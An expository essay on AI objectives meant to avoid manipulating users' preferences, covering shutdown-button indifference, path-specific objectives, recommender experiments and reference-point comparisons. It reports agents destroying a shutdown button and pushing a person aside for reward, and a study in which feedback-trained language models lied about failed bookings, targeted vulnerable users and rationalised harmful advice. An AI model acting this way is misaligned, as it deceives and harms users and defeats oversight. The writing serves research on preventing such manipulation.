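Jessica Taylor had described a similar objective in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), and credited the idea to Chris Olah. The agent's action A affects an outcome C partly through a channel B, and the agent should maximize the utility of C but ignore its own influence on B. Taylor's example is a machine with a shutdown button. Its utility is the number of paperclips it makes if nobody presses the button, and otherwise depends on how it shuts down.

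| Action | Utility if the button stays unpressed | Utility if someone presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which makes a human press the button | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, the agent samples one action to determine the button's state and scores a second, independent action against that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores better against the button states it produces. No single action is optimal by this rule. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making 10 paperclips would have scored better. If it always makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and shutting down would have scored better.

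The agent therefore has to randomize between shutting down and making paperclips. If it makes paperclips with probability q, shutting down scores 10q and making paperclips scores 10(1 − q), so both score 5 when q is ½. As Taylor wanted, this agent has no reason to press or destroy the button. But its real utility is always 0, because the button is unpressed whenever it shuts down and pressed whenever it makes paperclips.

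The problem comes from using the agent's own behaviour as the default. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests making the button artificially independent of the action, but the probability of a press then still depends on an assumed distribution over actions. With a path-specific objective, the designer chooses the default. If the default is to shut down at once, the agent calculates as if the button were unpressed, makes its 10 paperclips and lets the human press it.

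A commenter on Taylor's post raised another problem. Suppose someone will press the button if and only if a coin has landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press it, and a staple is worth 2 if they don't. An agent that sees the coin should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. Under Taylor's rule, the agent can't use the coin to predict the imagined button, which depends on its own imagined coin. The agent therefore always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. A path-specific objective with a policy baseline should avoid this mistake, because it derives the delicate state from the actual present, including the coin.

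### Pushing a person off the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a small environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The ice cream melts if the agent takes the long route. A person is standing on the short route, beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
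| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns a reward of 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so while the person is on the path, it scores every plan as if they will stay there. By that scoring, pushing them would not clear the short way, and taking it would earn no reward. The agent takes the long way instead, for a reward of 1.

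If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent calculates from the person's new position and takes the short way for a reward of 10. To test this, the researchers gave the agent a 10% chance of a random action at every step, so it sometimes barged by accident. They also calculated a corrected score, hidden from the agents, that subtracts 11 for barging.

| Agent | Average reward | Average corrected score |
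|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, some random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

A designer could have made the original reward penalize barging, but the example represents cases where nobody can specify the penalty.

An agent penalized for any change to the person's position might stop the person from voluntarily moving out of the way. The path-specific agent has no incentive to do this, but it is also indifferent to whether the person is harmed. If the environment had an action for pulling them out of the water, the agent would get no credit for taking it and would continue to the ice cream.

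The clumsy agent also earns more actual reward than the careful one, 1.43 compared with 1. A company that trained many such agents and kept those with the highest actual reward would favour the ones that have accidents, even though the agents themselves would still have no incentive to barge.

### Recommendations that change tastes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) had already found this kind of selection effect in systems that can improve their performance by changing their own inputs, such as a recommender that makes its users more predictable. A short-sighted learner doesn't normally exploit this, because the benefit comes later. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with modified copies of the best fifth. This replacement process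 does reward learners whose past actions made their present task easier.

One demonstration used a simple prediction task in which a deliberately wrong guess about one number made another number easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training taught the learner to guess correctly, but with population-based training, many learners made the wrong guess. In a simulated news service, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier and faster, and it changed the user base more for the same level of performance.

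Farquhar and colleagues reused the news simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the recommender sees a sample of users, picks an article type for each and gets a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal and appear more often in later samples. By assumption, users also grow more interested in whatever type of article they see. The researchers treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a service may try to win loyal users by serving them well but shouldn't try to change their interests.

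The experiment ran for 2,000 steps, and the best recommenders were copied every 10 steps. The path-specific versions changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. The fixed-state version scored each recommender as if users still had their initial interests. The policy baseline used the interests users would have developed from random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type grew slightly at every step.

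Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in interests, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. They were about as accurate as the ordinary recommender, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

Removing the incentive didn't stop users' interests from drifting. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing users their favourite topics. Removing the incentive helps because users' interests are manipulable, but the interests still change because they aren't stable. The experiment also can't show whether users were better off, because the researchers had no measure of good preferences.

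Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it made. It worked in the prediction task but not in the news service. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, swapping at first slowed the drift because it slowed learning. Eventually it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift became greater. They explain that swapping is a restricted form of policy baseline. Learners return to the same copies after a while, which leaves some of the incentive in place, and the copies grow less alike over time.

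### Effects that no experiment can measure

To use a path-specific objective outside a simulation, a designer has to estimate the scores. Except for effects over a single step, experiments can't identify these scores without further assumptions, because a part of the world can affect the reward both through a path that counts and through one that doesn't.

Suppose a recommender can show a user a political video. The video changes what the user's friends talk about, which affects the user's next click both directly and by shifting the user's opinions. To score the video, the designer needs to know what the user would click if the friends had talked about it but the user's opinions had developed as if they hadn't. An experimenter can show or withhold the video, but can't make the same conversation both happen and not happen.

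In a simulation, the designer can run both versions and combine them, but outside one, the designer has to make assumptions about how they relate. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points to the method for estimating preference drift from clicks as one set of assumptions that would be sufficient. He describes a recommender that earns reward for the clicks a user would give after seeing only inert posts, which don't change anyone's preferences. Those clicks are hypothetical, so the designer has to estimate them.

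Even a bad estimate removes the agent's incentive to influence the source of its reward, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does. A recommender with a wrong estimate of a user's default opinions will cater to the wrong opinions, but it gains nothing by changing the user's actual opinions. As with natural drift, the difficulty is keeping the agent's influence out of the data used to make the estimate. Carey and colleagues suggested training the click model on data from users who had each seen only one post, so that it couldn't pick up the effect of earlier posts. The commenter with the panda example pointed out that this would leave very little training data.

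### Influence through a stand-in

Armstrong and Gorman found that the influence can return even when the diagram shows no incentive. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player with an opponent. A stronger opponent with an expensive weapon will probably win, and the new player may credit the weapon and buy one. The designer wants to stop this, so the matching system must predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

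The method succeeds when two swords work equally well but one is plain and cheap and the other is flashy and expensive. A player who still ranked them equally would buy the cheap one, so the system gains nothing by sending an opponent who carries the flashy one.

Now suppose a mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is equally good but takes different skills. A player who loses to a mace starts to overrate maces and also to learn how they work. The system's data then contain only two kinds of player.

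| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | How to use a sword | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | How to use a mace | Favours the mace | Mace |

To score the choice of an opponent with a mace, the system has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original ranking. No such player appears in the data, so the data fit two models equally well. In one, purchases depend on the player's ranking, so the system predicts the longsword and the method works. In the other, purchases depend on what the player has learned, so the system predicts the mace, sends the opponent with the mace and manipulates players exactly as before.

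More data might include a few players with the missing combination, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on how this artist behaves.

The designer could also treat the player's knowledge as delicate. A commenter found that this helps, but that each further variable treated this way makes the system less able to raise purchases. With enough such variables, the method comes close to choosing opponents at random, which would be simpler to build. Carey and colleagues had warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy.

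### Side effects

A path-specific agent can also change people without any such mistake in its model. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who, given their current worldview, would be most interested in content that would also radicalize them. The agent recommends this content because it is interesting, and would do so even if the content had no effect on the user's views. But the effect on the user is the same as if the agent had been trying to radicalize them.

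One of the researchers who developed the concept of a control incentive accepted this point in reply to Armstrong and Gorman. His group added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish influence that is a means to reward from influence that is a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than the word suggests, because an agent whose reward is correlated with the delicate state can learn to behave as if it were manipulating that state on purpose. Carey later defined a separate impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether or not doing so helps it. A designer who checked for both incentives would at least know that the recommender is likely to radicalize this user, although the path-specific objective wouldn't prevent it.

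Whether side effects are tolerable depends on stability, which is hard to prove because a single harmful side effect disproves it, however many harmless ones came before. A manipulable state can't be stable under every possible behaviour, since an agent could stumble on the harmful actions by chance. Farquhar and colleagues think it is most reasonable to assume stability for systems that a designer can isolate, such as the code of a reward function, and for states that already withstand competing pressures. Carey considers it an open question whether the assumption holds for user opinions and his other examples. User opinions seem to me a much harder case, because a recommender acts on them every day for years, and small side effects can add up.

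### Deciding what is delicate

The method avoids ranking preferences, but someone still has to decide which parts of a person to protect, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In the news simulation, loyalty was treated as robust, so a recommender could earn full credit for making users come back more often. That is reasonable if they return because the articles are good. But the personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games also makes that user loyal, and an objective that treated loyalty as robust would reward it for that.

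Treating more of a person's mind as delicate has drawbacks too. If a tutor's designer treated everything in a student's mind as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for teaching her anything. Treating her knowledge as robust and her interests as delicate seems better, but the tutor would then ignore the extra learning that happens when she comes to enjoy statistics and studies more. It would therefore have no reason to choose a fascinating example over a dull one that teaches the same method equally well.

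## The references compared on the same cases, 2024 to 2026

A path-specific objective requires the designer to decide which parts of a person to protect, and every other standard requires a judgment of its own. The standards are hard to compare because researchers mostly tested them on different examples. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote eight objectives in the same notation and worked out the best policy under each for the same few cases.

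### Eight objectives in one notation

Let r(θ, t) stand for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), the score that a person in evaluative state θ would give to step t. The objectives differ mainly in which θ they use.

| Objective | What the agent maximizes |
|---|---|
| Real-time | E[Σ_t r(θ_t, t)] |
| Final | E[Σ_t r(θ_H, t)], where θ_H is the state at the end |
| Initial | E[Σ_t r(θ_0, t)] |
| Natural drift | E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ given π_noop) r(θ, t)] |
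| Constrained real-time | E[Σ_t r(θ_t, t)], using only policies that leave natural drift unchanged |
| Myopic | E[r(θ_t, t)] for the current step alone |
| Privileged | E[Σ_t r(θ*, t)], where θ* is the state the designer trusts |
| Unambiguously desirable | No single sum: every reachable θ must score the policy at least as high as inaction |

Final reward lets the person at the end of the period judge all of it, including the first step. The rationale is that people's judgments generally improve with time, so hindsight should be the best guide. But the agent can influence what that person is like by then.

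Some common training methods resemble these objectives, so a developer can adopt a reference point without choosing it. The match depends on what counts as a step. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles final reward if each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, and the myopic objective if each reply is a step. Training a recommender by reinforcement learning on clicks comes closest to the real-time objective.

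### Bob from both starting points

Natural Bob scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, while influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. Showing him conspiracy content leaves him influenced at the next step, and inaction leaves him natural. The table gives the totals over three steps, on the assumption that an ideally informed Bob would agree with natural Bob.

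| Objective | Starts natural: inaction / constant exposure | Best policy | Starts influenced: inaction / constant exposure | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 / −300 | Do nothing | −300 / 300 | Expose him throughout |
| Natural drift | 30 / −300 | Do nothing | −80 / −100 | Expose him once, then stop (120) |
| Idealized | 30 / −300 | Do nothing | 30 / −300 | Do nothing |
| Final | 30 / 300 | Expose him throughout | 30 / 300 | Expose him throughout |
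| Real-time | 30 / 100 | Expose him throughout | −80 / 300 | Expose him throughout |

The initial, natural-drift and idealized references give different results only when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist. In that case the idealized reference does best, because the designer chose which Bob to trust. If the designer had chosen influenced Bob instead, the same formula would expose him from either starting point.

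Under final reward, the system exposes Bob from either start, even over a single step. Under the myopic objective, as under the initial reference, it leaves natural Bob alone and exposes influenced Bob at every step. Under the constrained objective, it does nothing from either start, because Bob would return to his natural state after one step of inaction and the system may not prevent that. Unambiguous desirability also allows only inaction, because natural Bob scores any exposure lower than inaction.

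### Clickbait reverses the ranking

Suppose that, in the clickbait case, a user who still trusts the recommender scores clickbait at 3 and ordinary news at 2. After one piece of clickbait, the user is permanently disillusioned and scores clickbait at −2 and news at 0.

Over five steps, real-time reward gives 10 for showing news at every step and −5 for showing clickbait at every step. The best policy under real-time reward is to show news for four steps and clickbait on the last, for a total of 11, because the loss of trust then comes too late to lower the total. Final reward gives 10 for all news and −10 for all clickbait, and the best policy under it is to show news at every step.

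The initial reference gives totals of 15 for clickbait and 10 for news, as does natural drift if the default is to show news. Under the myopic objective, the agent shows clickbait once, because 3 is more than 2, and then shows news to a user whom the clickbait has disappointed.

The two objectives that converted Bob treat this user fairly well, while the initial and natural-drift references, which protected natural Bob, harm this user. The results reverse because conspiracy content makes Bob easier to please and clickbait makes the user harder to please. An objective that counts the changed person's scores therefore gives the system a reason to influence Bob and a reason not to disillusion the user, while an objective that ignores those scores gives it neither.

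Carroll and colleagues' table of best policies covers three more cases: Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life; Diana, who is tired and gets a nudge to exercise; and a man who drinks too little water. The comparison below omits the privileged objective because its results depend on which θ* the designer picks.

| Objective | Natural Bob | Derek | Trusting user | Tired Diana | Man who drinks too little |
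|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Exposes him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait on the last step | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Exposes him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her alone | Frightens him |
| Natural drift | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her alone | Frightens him |
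| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her alone | Frightens him more |
| Unambiguously desirable | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone | Frightens him |

The researchers marked each policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and warned that readers might disagree with their marks. Of the objectives in this table, only constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability received no "undesirable" mark, mostly because their policies were to do nothing. In the clickbait case, showing news counts as doing nothing.

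All these calculations assume that the designer knows every evaluative state a person could reach and how each action would change the person's state. Real designers would have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the objectives conflict even when nothing about the person is uncertain.

### Systems that plan further than they seem to

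The myopic objective needs only the person's present evaluation, so it looks like the easiest to apply. However, a system can look myopic and still learn to pursue long-term effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses one video at a time, as YouTube's did in 2016, but picks the video it predicts will be followed by the longest total session.

The company then retrains the predictor on the sessions that these choices produced. The new predictions reflect how the recommender now behaves later in a session, so the next version chooses videos that set up its own later recommendations. Repeating this is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the best policy for the whole session. Real recommenders filter and rerank their choices, and their users change for other reasons,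 so nobody knows how closely they follow this pattern.

Testing a system at only a few planning horizons can also miss an incentive to influence people. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would conclude that the system had no reason to influence anyone.

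### When the evaluations disagree

The clickbait case is normatively ambiguous, like Bob's, because no policy is optimal according to every evaluative state the user could reach. Real-time reward can also go wrong in unambiguous cases, which ought to be easy.

Carroll and colleagues construct a person who always prefers that the system do nothing. In her initial state, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15 in real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The system therefore influences her, although she scores this plan 10 points below inaction in either state.

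As in Bob's case, this result is defensible only if a point is worth the same in each of her evaluative states. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect a judgment that all her evaluative states share. I find that more persuasive, because the higher scores could just mean that the influence made her rate more generously.

### The same structure, opposite verdicts

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system will meet Bob or Diana. Their cases have the same payoffs and transitions, but the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Whatever objective the designer chooses, the system will treat one of them wrongly. Carroll and colleagues conclude that structure alone may not identify the right behaviour, even if there is exactly one right answer.

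One could object that the description leaves out the most important facts, which are that Bob came to believe something false while Diana found out how exercise makes her feel. Carroll and colleagues accept that a more complete description, including how each change came about, would give the two cases different structures. But they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts or express them as rewards.

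The reply is stronger than this suggests. Suppose the model records whether the system used a false statement to change the person, and counts the new evaluation only if the system didn't. The system would then leave Bob alone and could nudge Diana. Writing such a rule isn't difficult either. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective defined over the full history of a case can be turned into an ordinary reward function, provided the state includes that history.

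But the rule fails when the details change. A system could show Bob only true reports of government cover-ups until he believed in others that never happened. A trainer could tell Diana that a workout takes ten minutes when it takes fifteen, and she might be glad she went. The rule would count Bob's new evaluation and discard Diana's. The designer could add variables for selective evidence and harmless exaggeration, but would have to decide each time which facts make an influence acceptable. More information about a change only helps the designer apply a view of legitimate influence they already have.

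Philosophers have looked for such a view in the debate over nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Influenced Bob and energized Diana would both approve of what happened to them, so both cases pass. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that manipulation can produce this approval, and suggested requiring people to approve both before and after the nudge.

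For this stricter test, Pettigrew has in mind a judgment that gives some weight to how the person sees things at other times. A test that used only present evaluations would reject both cases, because tired Diana scores the nudge at −100. Suppose instead that she gives weight w to her energized evaluation and 1 − w to her present one. The scores then follow the same formulas as in the rival-app example, so she approves of the nudge if w is above about 35%. Natural Bob rejects the exposure if he gives no weight to what he would think as a conspiracy theorist.

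The test can therefore separate the two cases by using weights that each person can supply and that the payoffs don't contain. Carroll and colleagues doubt that these weights can be kept apart from the evaluations, since Bob's low score for exposure may already reflect what he thinks of becoming a conspiracy theorist. They also point out that reassessing the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans. A designer also faces the problem that the system might influence the weights. Asking for them before the system starts would prevent this but bring back some of the lock-in that comes with initial preferences.

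### Influence that every version of a person would accept

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal extends the before-and-after test to whole policies. It avoids deciding which influence is legitimate by requiring that

E_π[Σ_t r(θ, t)] ≥ E_{π_noop}[Σ_t r(θ, t)] for every reachable θ.

A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every evaluative state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy scores higher under one evaluative state without scoring lower under another.

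The rule permits some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system promoted, but the undecided Taylor and both future Taylors would rather have either career than stay stuck, so the rule permits both kinds of persuasion. It has no basis for choosing between them, so an arbitrary tie-break may decide Taylor's career. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future work could use voting rules or divide the gains fairly among a person's possible selves.

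In Bob's and Diana's cases, only inaction passes, because natural Bob scores every exposure below inaction and tired Diana scores every nudge below it. A single reachable state can rule out a policy, however unlikely the person is to end up in it. The rule is therefore stricter for systems that are more capable of changing people. A system that could turn people into ascetics, gamblers or fanatics would have to satisfy all of them before recommending a film, even if it never intended to change anyone that much.

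The protection also depends on what counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues used news as the default in the clickbait case because a recommender based on upvotes might show it, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If the default were instead an existing feed that showed only clickbait, the trusting user's evaluation, with the figures above, would drop by a point each time news replaced clickbait. Any switch to news would then fail the test, and the rule would require the system to keep serving clickbait.

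A policy can also pass the test without leaving the person feeling better. For example, frightening the man who drinks too little passes because two units of water score higher than one under both his original and his anxious evaluations, even though he ends up scoring his situation at −5. The test misses his anxiety because it compares outcomes under one fixed evaluation at a time, and worry lowers the anxious evaluation's score by the same amount whatever he drinks.

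The table sets these rules beside the reference points from earlier sections, with a case for each kind of error.

| Reference point | What it wrongly forbids | What it wrongly permits | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized preferences | Finding a man's lucky coin for him | Wearing down a patient's considered refusal of an operation | What the person would want after ideal reflection |
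| Initial preferences | Helping Charlie question his unhealthy thoughts | Serving clickbait forever | How the person at the start would score situations they had never met |
| A learning process the agent can't steer | Following a sincere correction that its model dismisses as careless | Harsh questioning to find out what someone wants | Which fact to learn, and how people's behaviour reflects it |
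| Preferences without the agent (natural drift) | Helping a student with the subject her tutor taught her to love | Placing bets for a man who never became a gambler | How this person would have changed under the chosen default |
| Real-time evaluation | Nudging Diana when only two steps remain | Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist | How each policy would change the person's later scores |
| Final evaluation | Leaving natural Bob alone | Converting Bob even in a single step | How the person would judge everything at the end |
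| Real-time evaluation with no change to natural drift | Warning a man who is drifting into gambling | Placing his bets once he gambles | His natural drift, and every effect of the system on it |
| Present evaluation, one step at a time | Nudging tired Diana | Serving a trusting user clickbait | What the person thinks now, and whether the system is really myopic |
| Better than inaction by every reachable evaluation | Nudging tired Diana | Frightening a man into drinking more water | Every state the person could reach, and what counts as inaction |

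### Language models trained on user feedback

These cases are invented, so they show which behavior an objective rewards but not whether training would find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it would with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama on the new ratings and had it talk to simulated users again.

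The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings, and each conversation lasted one or two turns. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases, but within a few rounds it was learning harmful behaviour in every setting.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | What the good rating reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | A desire the user already had |
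| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of travelling | A false belief, or a change of plan |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Leave out the dangers | A pleasant experience after trying it |
| Political questions | Agree with extreme opinions | An opinion the user already held |

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also trained the model with only 2% of users rating harmful replies highly. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than it had before training.

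The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove conversations it judged harmful, which in effect added a standard that didn't come from the user, helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to flag.

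These results show that training can teach a model to raise its score by exploiting users, but not that it changes what people want. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changed preferences. The experiments collected ratings from simulated users only during a short conversation, so they couldn't detect a lasting change.

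The distinction matters for the choice of reference point. In the therapy setting, the user wants encouragement before the model says anything, so an assistant that served the user's initial preferences would also give it. The reply could still count as wrong under an idealized reference or a rule from someone else. In the booking setting, the user wants a ticket throughout, so the lie counts as wrong under the initial reference as long as someone checks whether the ticket exists. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case because the model gains from a state that its own advice helped bring about, but the researchers describe the feedback in this setting as unrealistic.

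Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show more harm than training over one or two, so the study gives no evidence about slow, deliberate changes to a person. It also had no human users. To detect changed preferences, an experiment would need to ask people to score the same outcomes before using a system and again long afterwards, and compare their scores with those of people who hadn't used it.

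When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in private before replying, it almost always defended its harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its replies, but the result is still a reason not to let a system trained on user ratings estimate its users' idealized preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection.

### Standards that don't start from preferences

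Some researchers think the search for the right preferences is itself a mistake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two others reject the idea that an AI system should maximize the satisfaction of its user's preferences or, when it serves a group, the group's combined preferences. They argue that preferences shouldn't be treated as basic when describing what people value, learning what they value or deciding what a system should do. They think preference change is one of several problems that can't be solved while preferences are treated as basic.

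Carroll and colleagues cite this work when they concede that reward functions may be a poor way to express norms, or values based on what people could agree to. A norm can apply to how a system acts, whatever the person later thinks of the result. For example, an assistant could follow a rule against promoting claims it has good reason to think false. It would leave Bob alone whether he started out natural or influenced, without anyone having to decide which Bob was right.

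This seems to me the best answer to cases like Bob's, but it covers only part of an assistant's work. No plausible norm tells a music service which songs to play, so the service would still need some standard for what its listeners want. People also have to write and revise the norms. If users' approval decides which norms survive, a system that changes its users can eventually change its norms, and someone must then decide whose approval counts and when. The problem may be easier to manage for norms, because a norm that covers many people usually changes in public.

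A related approach asks which changes in a person's values are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's 2024 work on legitimate value change to show that this is hard to specify, a difficulty their own rule tried to avoid. They suggest letting people evaluate the change from one evaluative state to another, as well as the outcomes. Bob could then object to being converted, whatever he would enjoy afterwards. But after being influenced, he could approve of the same conversion, so a designer would still have to decide which of Bob's opinions to use.

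*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 proposal to constrain how systems shape what people want, addresses this problem with a more detailed account of preferences. People hold them at several levels and over different lengths of time, and partly form them while using a system. Diana may want to rest this evening and also to be fit by the summer. A record made when she is tired would capture her wish to rest but could miss her wish to be fit.

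The paper also argues that satisfying expressed preferences can't be the whole standard, because a system could meet it either by respecting people's agency or by shaping what they want until they comply. Bob and Diana's identical payoffs present the same difficulty. Describing the levels gives a designer more information, but it remains unclear which level should prevail when they conflict. For example, Diana's wish to be fit may be a lasting commitment or something she says every January and would happily give up.
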